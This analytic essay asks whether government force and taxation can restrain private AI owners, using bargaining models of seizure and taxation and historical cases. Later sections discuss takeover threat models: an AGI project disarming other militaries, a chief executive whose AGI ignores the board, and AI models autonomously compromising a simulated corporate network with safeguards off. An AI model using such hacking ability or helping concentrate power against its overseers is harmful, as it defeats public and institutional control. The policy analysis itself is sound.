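# State coercive and taxing power as a counterweight to private AI owners

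## What governments hold and what AI owners hold

Artificial intelligence may shift income from workers to owners. A business that now employs an accountant may instead pay an AI company for the same work, and the money then goes to that company's shareholders and suppliers. If this happens across much of the economy, a large share of what the economy produces will belong to *AI owners*, meaning the founders, shareholders and controlling bodies of the firms that build and run the most capable AI systems. Governments will still have armies, police, courts and tax offices. Do those powers slow the transfer of power to AI owners, or does using them lead to seizure, public ownership, or a merger of interests between the state and the firms?

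Whether a state can force AI owners to act against their wishes is a separate question from whether ordinary citizens are better off when it does. A government can, for example, overcome a company's resistance and keep the proceeds for its rulers.

### Force and taxes

The usual definition of the state comes from *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber. A group of people counts as a state if it successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. Weber defined states by this means because he thought it hopeless to define them by their aims. Private force, such as a security guard's, is legitimate only as far as the state permits it. To keep the monopoly, rulers need control of the material goods that force requires and staff who obey them, which in Weber's account takes pay and honor as well as belief in the rulers'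 legitimacy.

*Coercive power* is the ability to compel by force or the threat of it, through police, armies, courts, seizures and bans. *Taxing power* is the ability to take a regular share of income, wealth or transactions by law. It rests on coercive power, because without enforcement paying tax would be voluntary. In principle the best thing to tax is *economic rent*, meaning income above what is needed for an investment or activity to happen, since the investment would still go ahead if that income were taxed.

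Either power may act as a *counterweight*, meaning a power that can make owners act against their wishes and that does not depend on their consent. Even a company's sincere promise to share its profits is not a counterweight if the company can take it back.

### Property as a claim that courts enforce

AI owners hold property, which depends largely on the state. The American philosopher Morris Cohen argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that a property right is a relation between an owner and other people, and that its essence is the right to exclude them. Intangible assets such as patents and goodwill show this most clearly, and much of an AI company's value is intangible. If a rival copies a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers, the company still has the original, but it can sue because the law forbids the rival to have the copy.

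The legal economist Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that when a government protects property, it forces everyone except the owner to keep off, including people who would use the property peacefully. The owner can then lift the ban for a price. In Hale's example, someone who buys a bag of peanuts pays five cents for legal permission to eat them. Hale compared such payments to a tobacco tax, since people can avoid either one by going without the product, but must pay if they want it. Cohen even said that the law gives owners of income-producing property a power to tax future output.

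Hale attached no blame to the word "coercion", but *Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 reply, objects that by the same logic a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. That is a good reason to reserve "coercive power" for police, courts and the like, and to call what owners have "bargaining power". The objection does not refute Hale's factual point that much of the owner's bargaining power would disappear if the police and the courts stopped backing it.

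Hale also described how customers can restrain owners by withholding their cash, and workers by withholding their labor. The workers' power, unlike the customers', does not come from the law. AI that does the work would weaken the workers' power. Customers could still withhold their cash, but those who had lost their wages would have less of it. More of the burden of restraining owners would then fall on the state.

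A government cannot necessarily shut down an AI company by ceasing to protect it, because courts enforce property claims against governments too. Cohen's example was a US Supreme Court decision against a minimum wage law, which Cohen took to mean that some sovereignty had passed from the state to private employers. Owners can also be strong without the state being weak. In *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, the legal scholar Thomas Merrill replies to Cohen that people who want strong property rights against strangers and trading partners will want plenty of help from the state. Some of what AI owners hold is not a legal claim, such as the services of engineers who know how the systems work and can resign if a judge awards the shares to somebody else.

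### Four outcomes and how to recognize them

Government pressure on an AI company can end in restraint, expropriation, nationalization or fusion. Soft nationalization should be treated as a separate outcome.

| Outcome | Meaning | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Owners keep the firm but act otherwise than they would choose | The firm pays, discloses or withholds something it had fought over, and still runs the rest of its business |
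| Expropriation | The state takes private property without full compensation, openly or through taxes and rules that have the same effect | Owners lose their title or nearly all its value, and receive less than the firm was worth before the threat |
| Nationalization | Ownership of the firm passes to the state, with or without compensation | The state appears on the share register as the owner |
| Soft nationalization | The state controls important decisions of a firm that stays in private ownership | Officials choose directors, or must approve customers, products or large training runs |
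| State-firm fusion | Rulers and owners depend on each other and share gains, so that neither restrains the other on behalf of outsiders | Officials drop investigations, waive liability or skip competitive tenders, and benefits flow back to them |

The rows overlap in places. Nationalization without payment is also expropriation, and a firm can pass through several of these conditions in turn.

Soft nationalization is the hardest to define. The policy analyst S. Yash Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes (shares in a firm, with or without votes), subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes. By that definition, Kalash writes, the nationalization of AI has already begun. But the definition is too broad, because a subsidy need not give officials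 any say over the firm, and a small stake without votes brings the state money but no say in decisions. A veto does count, because an official who can block a sale or a product has taken over part of running the company.

Kalash warns that once a government owns shares in a company, its officials have a reason to go easy on the company when deciding whether to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break it up. A share purchase that politicians present as public control could therefore be a step toward fusing the state with the company.

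Two cases are hard to classify under these definitions. The first is a punitive tax that bankrupts a firm. If an AI company earns $10 billion a year before tax, a 60 percent tax on profits leaves its owners $4 billion and a working business, which is restraint. A levy of $15 billion a year on that company alone is more than it earns, so it must borrow or sell assets to pay, and eventually it has nothing left to sell. The owners have then lost the firm without compensation, which is expropriation even though no official seized anything. The state has also nationalized the business if the tax office takes the data centers in settlement and runs them, but not if rivals buy them at auction. Bankruptcy alone doesn't show that a tax was expropriation, since badly run firms fail under mild taxes. It matters more whether the tax singled the firm out and whether a competent owner could have paid it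 out of income.

The other case is a private arms maker whose only customer is its own government. The defense ministry decides what the factory makes, though it owns no shares and has issued no order. If the ministry has other suppliers and the firm has no other buyers, this is soft nationalization by contract. If the ministry has no other supplier, the two depend on each other, which meets one of the two conditions for fusion. The other condition is that both gain at outsiders' expense, for instance through inflated prices that auditors let pass and board seats for retired generals. An arms maker that faces real audits, and sometimes loses, does not meet the definition of fusion even if it is the only supplier in the country.

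### Why one side's gain need not be the other's loss

Fusion is possible because states and firms can grow stronger together. Stanford researchers Singh and Reuel built a framework around this in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (2025). They define power as the ability of a state or an AI firm to influence, constrain or enable the other. Either can use political, economic or technical means to strengthen or weaken the other, and they give one case for each of the four combinations.

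The European Union is their example of a state weakening firms. Its Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of annual turnover, and its AI Act adds compliance costs. This comes close to a zero-sum contest between the state and the firms.

The Chinese state and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, however, both gain from their relationship. Singh and Reuel report that DeepSeek's models have gone into hundreds of products and government services, and into mass surveillance systems. In return, the state gets a source of national pride and a chatbot that follows its line on Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. But the arrangement harms the people under surveillance, so the fact that a state and an AI owner can both gain is not in itself reassuring.

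Their example of a firm weakening states is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election. Facebook and Instagram also carried dissent and uncensored news inside Russia until the Russian government banned both platforms in 2022. The ban shows that a state can use coercive power as intended against a very large private owner and still leave its citizens worse off, because Russian users lost a source of news.

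Singh and Reuel's example of a state strengthening firms is the second Trump administration, which repealed its predecessor's order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers. Their account is inconsistent about the source of the money, describing it in one passage as an intended investment by the Department of Energy and in another as coming from a partnership of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. A government has more bargaining power if it pays for data centers than if it only makes them easier to build, because it can attach conditions to the money.

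The framework sorts cases well but, as Singh and Reuel admit, it doesn't measure anything, so it cannot show which tendency is stronger. They also concede that it leaves out second-round effects. For example, a firm that helps with surveillance strengthens the state at first, but the state may later be unable to govern without the firm.

### Institutional lag and the size of the firms

Singh and Reuel add that an apparent loss of state power may only reflect *institutional lag*, the time political institutions take to adapt to a shift in economic power.

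Cohen's lecture describes how English land law kept feudal rules into the twentieth century, even though the country's best legal scholars had ridiculed them. The rules survived because they kept land off the market, and so in the hands of aristocratic families whose political power rested on it. Then the budget of 1910 proposed to tax land in a way that would force it onto the market. The budget passed after a bitter fight, which Cohen says ended the effective power of the House of Lords. Parliament cleared away much of the old property law in 1925. Cohen gives the tax a great deal of the credit, perhaps too much, since a world war came in between. The government already had the power to tax, but it took a long time to find a majority willing to use that power against the people who benefited from the old rules.

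The early monarchs whom Weber described first had to take armies, officials and finances away from people who held them in their own right. The case for expecting a shorter lag with AI is that a modern government already has a tax office and a police force. But it still has to agree to use them, and owners can lobby in the meantime.

AI owners may not need much time to build up great wealth. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Its revenue grew twelvefold in about the time a legislature needs to pass one budget. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

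The US government is still far larger. It spent $1.99 trillion more than it collected in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Treasury figures in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would cover less than 4 percent of that deficit. The $1.3 trillion valuation also depends on investors' assumption that courts will keep enforcing the legal claims behind it and that taxes will stay bearable, so a serious bill in Congress could lower it in a day. But a government that borrows $2 trillion a year needs money, which could push it toward taxing AI owners or toward keeping them happy.

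### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on which outcome to expect. Models of bargaining between a ruler and an owner can help predict when a threat to seize a firm is believable and how the owner will respond, but their conclusions depend on assumptions that still need checking. Arguments about AI and force concern whether Weber's state monopoly on legitimate force survives once private firms supply the systems that do the work of soldiers and police. These arguments go beyond the available evidence because no state has been through that change in full. Tax models and records can show how much of a firm's profit a government can tax and how much profit firms have moved out of reach in the past.

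Historical cases cover the whole sequence from the first grant of privilege to the end of the firm. They include company-states such as the East India Company (chartered traders that also governed territory, raised troops and collected taxes), the American trusts, wartime seizures, and private owners in Russia and China. These cases can show that an outcome is possible and the steps that led to it, but not how common it is, since people mostly remember the dramatic endings. Statistical studies of many seizures are better evidence of frequency, and experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but both cover other industries and periods. The dealings between governments and AI firms in 2025 and 2026, including the American government's dispute with Anthropic, are the most direct evidence, but most are too recent to have been resolved.

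## Models of bargaining between a ruler and an owner

A government with police and an army could take everything an AI company owns within its borders. Governments have long been able to do this to companies on their soil, but have seldom used that power fully. Between 1960 and 1976, when seizures were much more common than in the 1980s, 76 poorer countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up their property. Those firms held only 4.4 percent of the foreign-owned investment in those countries, according to earlier research cited in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990).

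Several models explain a ruler's restraint toward owners without assuming that the ruler is kind or respects the law. In these models, a ruler holds back only if taking more today would leave less to take later. Whether AI owners can rely on that restraint depends on what a government would lose by seizing their firms.

### The ruler who lives off taxes

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that roving bandits leave people little reason to produce anything, so there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes a fixed share every year will collect more. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

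*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) turned this story into a formal model. The ruler picks the tax rate, *t*, that maximizes revenue, which is *t* times output. Output falls as the rate rises because people work and invest less. Suppose output is 100(1−*t*), so it is 100 with no tax and zero with a tax of 100 percent. Revenue is then 100*t*(1−*t*), which is highest at a rate of 50 percent, where output is 50 and the ruler collects 25. At 80 percent, the ruler would collect only 16.

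The ruler also has a selfish reason to pay for roads, courts and defense, because they raise the output that the ruler taxes. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire 2001) models the ruler as maximizing tax revenue minus spending on these public goods. Such a ruler keeps spending until the last dollar raises output by 1/*t* dollars, where *t* is the tax rate, or two dollars at a rate of 50 percent. Citizens would want the spending to continue until the last dollar raised output by just one dollar, so a selfish ruler provides some public goods but fewer than citizens want.

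A voting majority that controls the tax rate prefers a lower rate than an autocrat would, because its members also earn market income, which high taxes shrink. With the same formula for output, if a majority receives all the tax revenue and earns half of after-tax income, its best tax rate for transfers to itself is zero. McGuire and Olson call a group with such a large stake in the economy "super-encompassing". The best rate rises to 25 percent if the majority earns a third of after-tax income and to 44 percent if it earns a tenth.

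AI automation may cut the majority's share of market income. Voters who live on wages have a reason to keep taxes moderate, but they lose that reason as their wages disappear. The model therefore implies that demand for taxes on owners will grow as AI takes over paid work. It doesn't show that voters will get these taxes, because it assumes they already control tax policy.

### When capital can leave

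Taxes reduce output more if owners can move their capital abroad. Suppose output is 100(1−2*t*). The ruler's best rate is now 25 percent, which raises 12.5. Output at that rate is 50, the same as when capital could not leave, but 12.5 of it has moved from the ruler to the owners, who now keep 37.5 instead of 25. A ruler who kept charging 50 percent would collect nothing, because all the capital would have left.

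The ruler also spends less on public goods. A ruler whose share of any increase in output falls from half to a quarter stops spending when the last dollar adds four dollars to output, rather than two. Citizens who own no mobile capital may then have worse roads and courts, even though the ruler takes a smaller share of the economy.

Owners can bargain for influence over policy as well as a lower tax rate. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that governments in need of revenue may defer to taxpayers' wishes on policy to make them more willing to pay. In their model, taxpayers with more mobile assets can get better terms. The rise of parliaments in Western Europe inspired the model, but Bates and Lien also use it to explain how particular parts of the private sector gain control over public policy. The government makes concessions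 to people who might move their money elsewhere, a group that could include AI owners but excludes most voters.

In Olson's account of how the vote spread in England, people without the vote gained it partly because those who already had it profited from dealing with them, and partly because suppressing them was expensive. If AI does most of the work, excluded groups will have less to offer.

An AI company is only partly mobile. Its data centers are hard to move, but its engineers can emigrate and it can copy its models to computers abroad. A government would therefore collect more from a tax on activity tied to the data centers than from one the company could avoid by moving staff or models.

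### Investment strikes and the taxes that avoid them

Owners can punish a government without leaving the country. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and "The Market as Prison" (1982) that officials depend on private owners for jobs and growth. If a proposed law threatens profits, owners put off investing, unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. Each owner is only avoiding a bad investment, so this can happen even if owners don't conspire or dislike the government.

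Lindblom thought a government could avoid the punishment in one way, by guaranteeing a firm's profits in exchange for control over its decisions. An AI company that accepted this offer would be under soft nationalization, and taxpayers would bear its business risk.

Many Marxists and free-market economists believed that governments must protect the interests of those who own productive wealth. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested this belief with a formal model and found it false when governments tax the profits that owners consume rather than those they reinvest. Under such taxes, which escape Lindblom's constraint, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners was compatible with continued private investment.

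Suppose a company spends $100 million on computers that will bring in $120 million after one year and then be worthless, a return of 20 percent. If the government taxes profits at 50 percent but lets the company deduct the whole investment at once from its other profits, the company saves $50 million in tax this year and pays $60 million next year. It puts in $50 million of its own money and gets back $60 million, which is still a return of 20 percent, because the state has in effect paid for half the computers and taken half the proceeds.

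Buckley and Rasmusen (2000), in *The Uneasy Case for the Flat Tax*, describe any income tax as an equity claim in the state's economy. The comparison is almost exact when investment is fully deductible, because the state then shares the cost as well as the profit. But an owner who has only one project this good may still want to leave, because he would rather keep $20 million abroad than $10 million at home.

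Przeworski and Wallerstein found some truth in Lindblom's claim. A tax that does no harm once it is in force can reduce investment while owners wait for it. In the example, suppose there is no tax this year and the legislature announces that the 50 percent tax will start next year. The company would get no deduction for the $100 million but would owe $60 million on the proceeds. It would lose $40 million, so it wouldn't buy the computers. A legislature that spent three years debating a tax on AI profits could deter investment for three years, even if the tax would be harmless once in force. It could prevent most of that damage by promising to honor deductions for anything firms bought during the debate, if firms believed the promise.

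### Promises after the money is spent

A *credible commitment* is a promise that its maker will later have reason to keep or be unable to break. Olson pointed out that an autocrat cannot easily make one, because an autocrat can overrule any judge who tries to enforce it. The risk of confiscation grows when the autocrat expects to lose power soon. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than that year's tax on it, and at the extreme becomes a roving bandit again.

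Elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats, as Olson admitted. Investors still trust democracies because independent courts outlast elections. But courts that can stop a president from seizing a company can also make the threat of seizure less credible. A democracy therefore gives up some coercive power over owners in return for more investment.

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe how a government's bargain with a foreign company changes over time. A government that wants a mine offers tax cuts and subsidies to attract a company that can build it. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the government asks for better terms. Vernon later summed up the government's new attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, *The realist adjusts the sails*, 2000).

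Oil and mining fit this pattern well, and many of the statistical tests of these models cover the oil industry, but manufacturing fits it less well. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained how governments treated these companies, but the companies' position did not inherently weaken over time. AI is closer to manufacturing than to mining in this respect, because a model loses value quickly and the government will want the next one.

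Thomas and Worrall still expected the host government's share to grow in manufacturing, unless something especially strong prevented it. But they mention research on the Mexican car industry, which found that local businesses came to depend on the foreign car makers and lobbied for them. Businesses that depend on an AI company's models would have the same reason to defend that company.

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a company and a government can keep an agreement that no court will enforce. Each year the company decides how much to invest, and luck then affects how much the project produces. The government either accepts its agreed payment or confiscates all of that year's output. If it confiscates the output, the company never invests there again. The agreement is *self-enforcing* if the agreed payment, plus the value today of all future payments, is at least as large as what the government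 could confiscate now.

If the government and the company deal with each other for only one year, the government always confiscates, and a company that knows this never invests. The same thing happens if both sides know which year will be the last. Even without a known last year, the agreement can hold only if the government cares about the future.

A government's *discount factor*, the value it places today on a dollar that will arrive in a year, measures how much it cares about the future. In one of Thomas and Worrall's examples, good and bad years are equally likely. The ideal investment is 1 a year, which produces 4 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or 2 a year on average. The company can therefore afford to pay the government at most 2 in each good year, or 1 a year on average. In a good year, the government can accept 2 and expect an average of 1 in every later year, or it can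 take all 4 and get nothing afterward. It prefers the first option only if its discount factor is at least two-thirds.

The company protects itself from confiscation by investing little at first and delaying its payments to the government. If the discount factor is 7/8, the formulas in this example imply that the company first invests 26 percent of the ideal amount, then 43, 71 and 100 percent after successive good years. The government receives nothing until the year before investment reaches its peak. As the payments come closer, the government has more to lose by confiscating, so the company can safely invest more.

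A patient government might therefore tax a young AI industry lightly in order to collect more later, so light taxes don't prove that the industry's owners have captured the government. But Thomas and Worrall assume that the government will still be able to confiscate everything later. If AI owners gain the means to resist taxation in the meantime, the government will have given up early revenue without collecting more later.

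The company's threat to stay away forever is also somewhat hard to believe, since both sides would profit from resuming their deal. Thomas and Worrall reworked the model to let them do so after a seizure. Investment still started low and rose, but the government had to be more patient. In a simple example without good and bad years, the discount factor needed for the ideal level of investment increased from 0.5 to about 0.71.

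A punishment also stops working once it has been used. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to countries that took American property and did not settle within six months. The president invoked it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalized the petrol distribution facilities of three American oil companies. Having already lost its aid, the Sri Lankan government then took nearly all the others.

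### What a seizure would bring in

In Thomas and Worrall's main model, the government cannot run the project after seizing it, but a government that took over an AI company would probably try to keep it running. Suppose the company earns 100 every year before tax, the tax rate is 25 percent and the ruler's discount factor is 0.9. Taxing the company brings in 25 a year, starting this year, which is worth 25/(1−0.9), or 250, today. Seizing it would bring in 100 a year, worth 1,000, if the seizure did no damage. The ruler therefore gains from seizure unless it destroys more than 75 percent of the profit.

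Growth that depends on private ownership makes seizure less attractive. Suppose profits grow by 8 percent a year in private hands but stop growing after a seizure. The tax payments are then worth 25/(1−0.9×1.08), or about 893, and seizure pays only if it destroys less than about 11 percent of the profit. If profits grew by 8.4 percent instead, even a seizure that did no immediate damage would lose the ruler money.

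| Growth under private owners | Growth after seizure | Value of the taxes | Value of the seized firm, before damage | Seizure pays if the share of profit destroyed is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 250 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 8% | None | 893 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 8% | 8% | 893 | 3,571 | 75% |

If the company would grow just as fast after being seized, the threshold goes back to 75 percent. Growth therefore protects the owners only if the company would grow more slowly without them.

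An impatient ruler gains less from waiting. With a discount factor of 0.5 and growth of 8 percent that a seizure would stop, seizing pays only if it destroys less than about 73 percent of the profit, almost the same threshold as with no growth. A president who fears losing office next year may be this impatient even if the country would gain from patience. Owners who resist every tax increase make seizure more tempting, because a higher tax rate reduces what the ruler would gain from it. At a rate of 50 percent instead of 25, and with no growth, seizure pays only if it destroys less than half the profit, because the ruler already collects half.

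### Engineers, model weights and self-improving AI

AI companies differ in how much of their value a government could keep after a seizure, because engineers can quit. If a seizure drove away enough of them to destroy 60 percent of the profit, the seized company in the example would be worth 400 to the ruler. That is less than the 893 in taxes from a private company growing at 8 percent, but more than the 250 from one that had stopped growing, so the threat of resignations protects a growing company much better than a mature one.

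This protection depends on the engineers rather than the owners, since the engineers can leave the shareholders as well as the state. A government could offer them better pay or shares in the new company, and some might prefer to work for the public.

Data centers and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are easier to hold. Soldiers can guard the building, and the model can keep serving customers the next morning. The seized company falls behind later, when rivals release better models. Suppose its profit is unharmed at first but then shrinks by 30 percent a year. The company is then worth about 270 to the ruler, barely more than the 250 in taxes from a private company that never grows. Seizure therefore pays only if it initially cuts profit by less than 8 percent.

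Thomas and Worrall list ways in which companies have made seizure less attractive to governments. Companies chose technology that was hard to run without outside help, kept producing innovations, spread their operations across countries or held back crucial investments. Imperial Oil, for example, split a tar sands project in Canada into six stages, and an executive said the company wanted to make sure "the incentives are still there". AI companies could copy several of these methods, such as by keeping their next model in another country, or by training it only after the government had kept its promises about the last one.

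If AI can do the research that produces better AI, a government that seized such a system and enough chips to run it might no longer need the engineers. The seized company could then grow as fast as it would have under private ownership, and seizure would pay unless it destroyed more than 75 percent of the profit. Owners might respond by building systems that stop working if seized, but a government that learned of this could demand access before the systems were finished.

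Fast growth also makes the timing of seizure more important. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of future taxes becomes infinite once growth exceeds about 11 percent a year, which implies that a ruler should wait forever. But no company grows that fast forever, so a sensible ruler would collect taxes while the company grew quickly under its owners and reconsider seizure when growth slowed. Rapid growth may therefore only postpone the danger of seizure.

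If investors expect AI to reach a point where the state no longer needs their money or skill, they are in the same position as the company in Thomas and Worrall's model in its last year. They would want protection before that point, such as the safeguards for investors that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed. But that protection depends on the state keeping its promise when breaking it would be most profitable, and a state that no longer needs new investment has little to fear from angry investors.

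### Rulers who want control more than revenue

The most important thing these models omit is that rulers may want something other than money. Olson recognized that the main social costs of autocracy came from rulers' appetite for military power, prestige and territory. But rulers in his model pay for these things with taxes, so they still have a reason to keep the economy productive. AI might give a ruler surveillance, weapons or propaganda directly, and a ruler who wants them may accept a large loss of revenue to get them.

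In the example with 8 percent growth, suppose seizure destroys half the profit and ends the growth. The seized company is worth 500 to the ruler, compared with 893 in taxes, so a ruler who wants only revenue leaves it alone. But if control of the company is worth more than about 39 a year to the ruler beyond the revenue, which is well under half of the company's annual profit, the ruler gains more from seizing it. A government that feared a rival country's AI, or its own opposition, could easily value control that highly.

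Economic motives explain many seizures, but perhaps not the largest. Thomas and Worrall cite a finding that, after 1960, mass seizures for ideological reasons occurred in only a small minority of the countries that took foreign companies. They also report an estimate that governments took nearly 20 percent of all foreign-owned assets without compensation from 1956 to 1972. Cuba accounted for most of this. During his revolution, Fidel Castro promised to take everything from foreign companies, down to the nails in their shoes. A model of a ruler who protects future tax revenue would not have predicted these seizures.

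The models also treat the government as one person, but a finance ministry may want tax revenue while an army wants the technology, and a court may block them both. The government also has options besides taxing a company or seizing it. It can demand a copy of the model weights or a veto over who may use the model. Either would give officials much of the control they want without driving away the company's staff or ending its growth.

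These models mostly leave out the owners' choices. An owner who expects a ruler to seize the company in order to control it can offer that control in advance. If the company does the surveillance the ruler wants and keeps paying its taxes, the ruler gains nothing more by taking the shares. The owners keep their profits and the ruler avoids running a business. The people under surveillance would probably be worse off than if the company had refused, and perhaps no better off than if the government had seized it.

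## Arguments about force when private AI supplies it

The bargaining models assume that a ruler who decides to seize a company can do so. That was a safe assumption for mines and car factories, whose owners could not fight an army, but it is less safe for companies whose products can break into computer networks and may one day design weapons. If AI owners could defend themselves against the state, or if the state could not defend itself without them, the state could not force them to pay taxes.

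### Why a company may be the least likely ruler

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can do. If the first AGI quickly improved itself far beyond human ability, the project that controlled it might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other military power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, compares three kinds of project that might get there first: a private company, a project led by one government, and a consortium of governments. Forethought thinks the company is the least likely to end up ruling, for three reasons:

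1. Its government starts with far more force than the company has.
2. The government can monitor what the company does.
3. Once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful, the government can take control of it by force, or threaten to.

The conclusion also needs some premises that Forethought doesn't spell out:

4. Officials notice the danger while they can still do something about it.
5. They are willing to act.
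6. They can hold what they take.

The claim is only comparative, so a company could be the least likely of the three to rule and still have a fair chance of doing so. The owners might also lose their company. Forethought expects the government to step in if a private company gets close to AGI first, which would still lead to a government-led project, but a hastily set up one. The government would then be nationalizing the company, fully or softly, rather than restraining it. Forethought would prefer governments to lead from the start, partly because company boards are untested at governing political power, and a chief executive whose AGI obeyed orders might ignore the board.

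No company has ever been in this position, so nobody can check the premises against past cases, but it is still possible to work out what the state would need to win. It must still have enough force when it matters, and officials must notice in time, be willing to act, and be able to hold what they take. If each of these four steps has an 80 percent chance, given the steps before it, the chance that all four happen is about 41 percent. These numbers are invented, and a company could fail to rule for other reasons, such as competition from other companies. But someone who is fairly confident of each step should be much less confident that the state would win.

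### How much force AI companies have

Governments are far ahead of AI companies in money and force today. No company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and AI companies have no soldiers. The form of force where they have made the most visible progress is hacking, which they can do with computers they already own.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the best recent measure of AI's ability to attack computer networks. The institute, part of the British government, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five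 hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model the institute had tested completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges but none in the hardest category, "elite". The institute also ran its test with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the public might not get the same results. That caveat matters less here, because a company can run its own models without safeguards.

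A company with this ability might steal a ministry's plans or disrupt its payments, but it could not patrol a city or stop the police from arresting its directors. Its data centers stand on land that some government polices, and they need electricity, cooling and new chips. Officers could cut the power without understanding the model. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay, similarly argues that AI would have to improve very fast for a company to escape a determined government with jurisdiction where its staff and leaders live.

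This is a strong reply to the claim that software makes territory irrelevant, but it mainly helps the few governments that have the data centers. A country that rents its AI from abroad has no data centers to switch off. Conversely, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI companies could one day carry out the equivalent of a national strike against a country by denying it access to critical applications.

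Even the home government may find it hard to shut the company down. If hospitals, banks and the police all run on the company's models, turning off its data centers also stops their services. The company could also keep a copy of the model in another country. The government can still destroy the company's business at home, but that threat is believable only if the government can bear the damage to everyone else.

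### Noticing in time

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, expects AI to advance faster than regulation, because officials need time to draft, vet and introduce rules. If AI passes quickly through the human range of ability, any system that relies entirely on ordinary regulation will fall behind. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, which nobody could run by issuing regulatory codes. Commanders in the field have to use their judgment, so the outcome depends heavily on who they are.

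If AI made AI research ten times faster, a law that took a year to pass would come after ten years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Even at the current pace, only about seven months separated the partial successes in April from GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record in November, and few legislatures pass a major law that quickly. Officials who follow the subject closely can be surprised too. Constantin reported that Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's chief executive, wrote of the simulated network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

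Still, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release. Governments can therefore learn about some dangerous abilities before the public gets them, at least when a company cooperates, but they may not learn about them before the company does. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no release date to prompt a test, and the company's rapid progress might depend on such a model.

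Bostrom proposes bringing officials closer to the company. A task force could meet its leaders regularly, government staff could work inside it, or an oversight board could monitor it continuously. The essay on government control describes a less formal scenario, in which a couple of officials visit each leading company and politely ask to follow its progress, with an implied threat of legal action. Its author expects national-security staff to see the importance of AGI before elected politicians do.

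The essay also argues that existing laws on military technology would be enough to control AGI if courts took its potential seriously. The author claims no legal expertise and relied partly on chatbots for the list of laws, so this is weak evidence about what a court would allow. But Bostrom describes similar powers that American officials already hold over arms makers. They can place government employees at a contractor's facilities, and under the Defense Production Act they can make a company disclose its capabilities and put government orders first. The government would therefore not be helpless without a special AI law, though it is much less certain that anyone would use these powers early enough.

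### Willingness to act

The best time for a government to act is before a company becomes dangerous, when there is the least evidence that it ever will. If officials intervene early, they may destroy a successful business that would never have become dangerous, but by the time they have proof, the company may be much harder to control.

Owners can encourage officials to wait. Bostrom notes that American arms makers have protected themselves from the government fairly well by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts. AI companies could try the same methods and warn that any restriction would help China. The Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, worries about violent seizures of power but also expects people who grow extremely rich from AI to turn their wealth into other kinds of power, much as rich people do now.

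Bostrom nevertheless thinks AI companies may be more vulnerable to seizure than arms makers are. They could earn enormous profits while employing few people for their size, and voters may blame them for lost jobs. Carvalho, by contrast, describes a scenario in which politicians who want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then absorb much of the economy, and security concerns turn them into public-private partnerships inside the security state. Carvalho presents this as part of a catastrophe that is unlikely but deserves attention.

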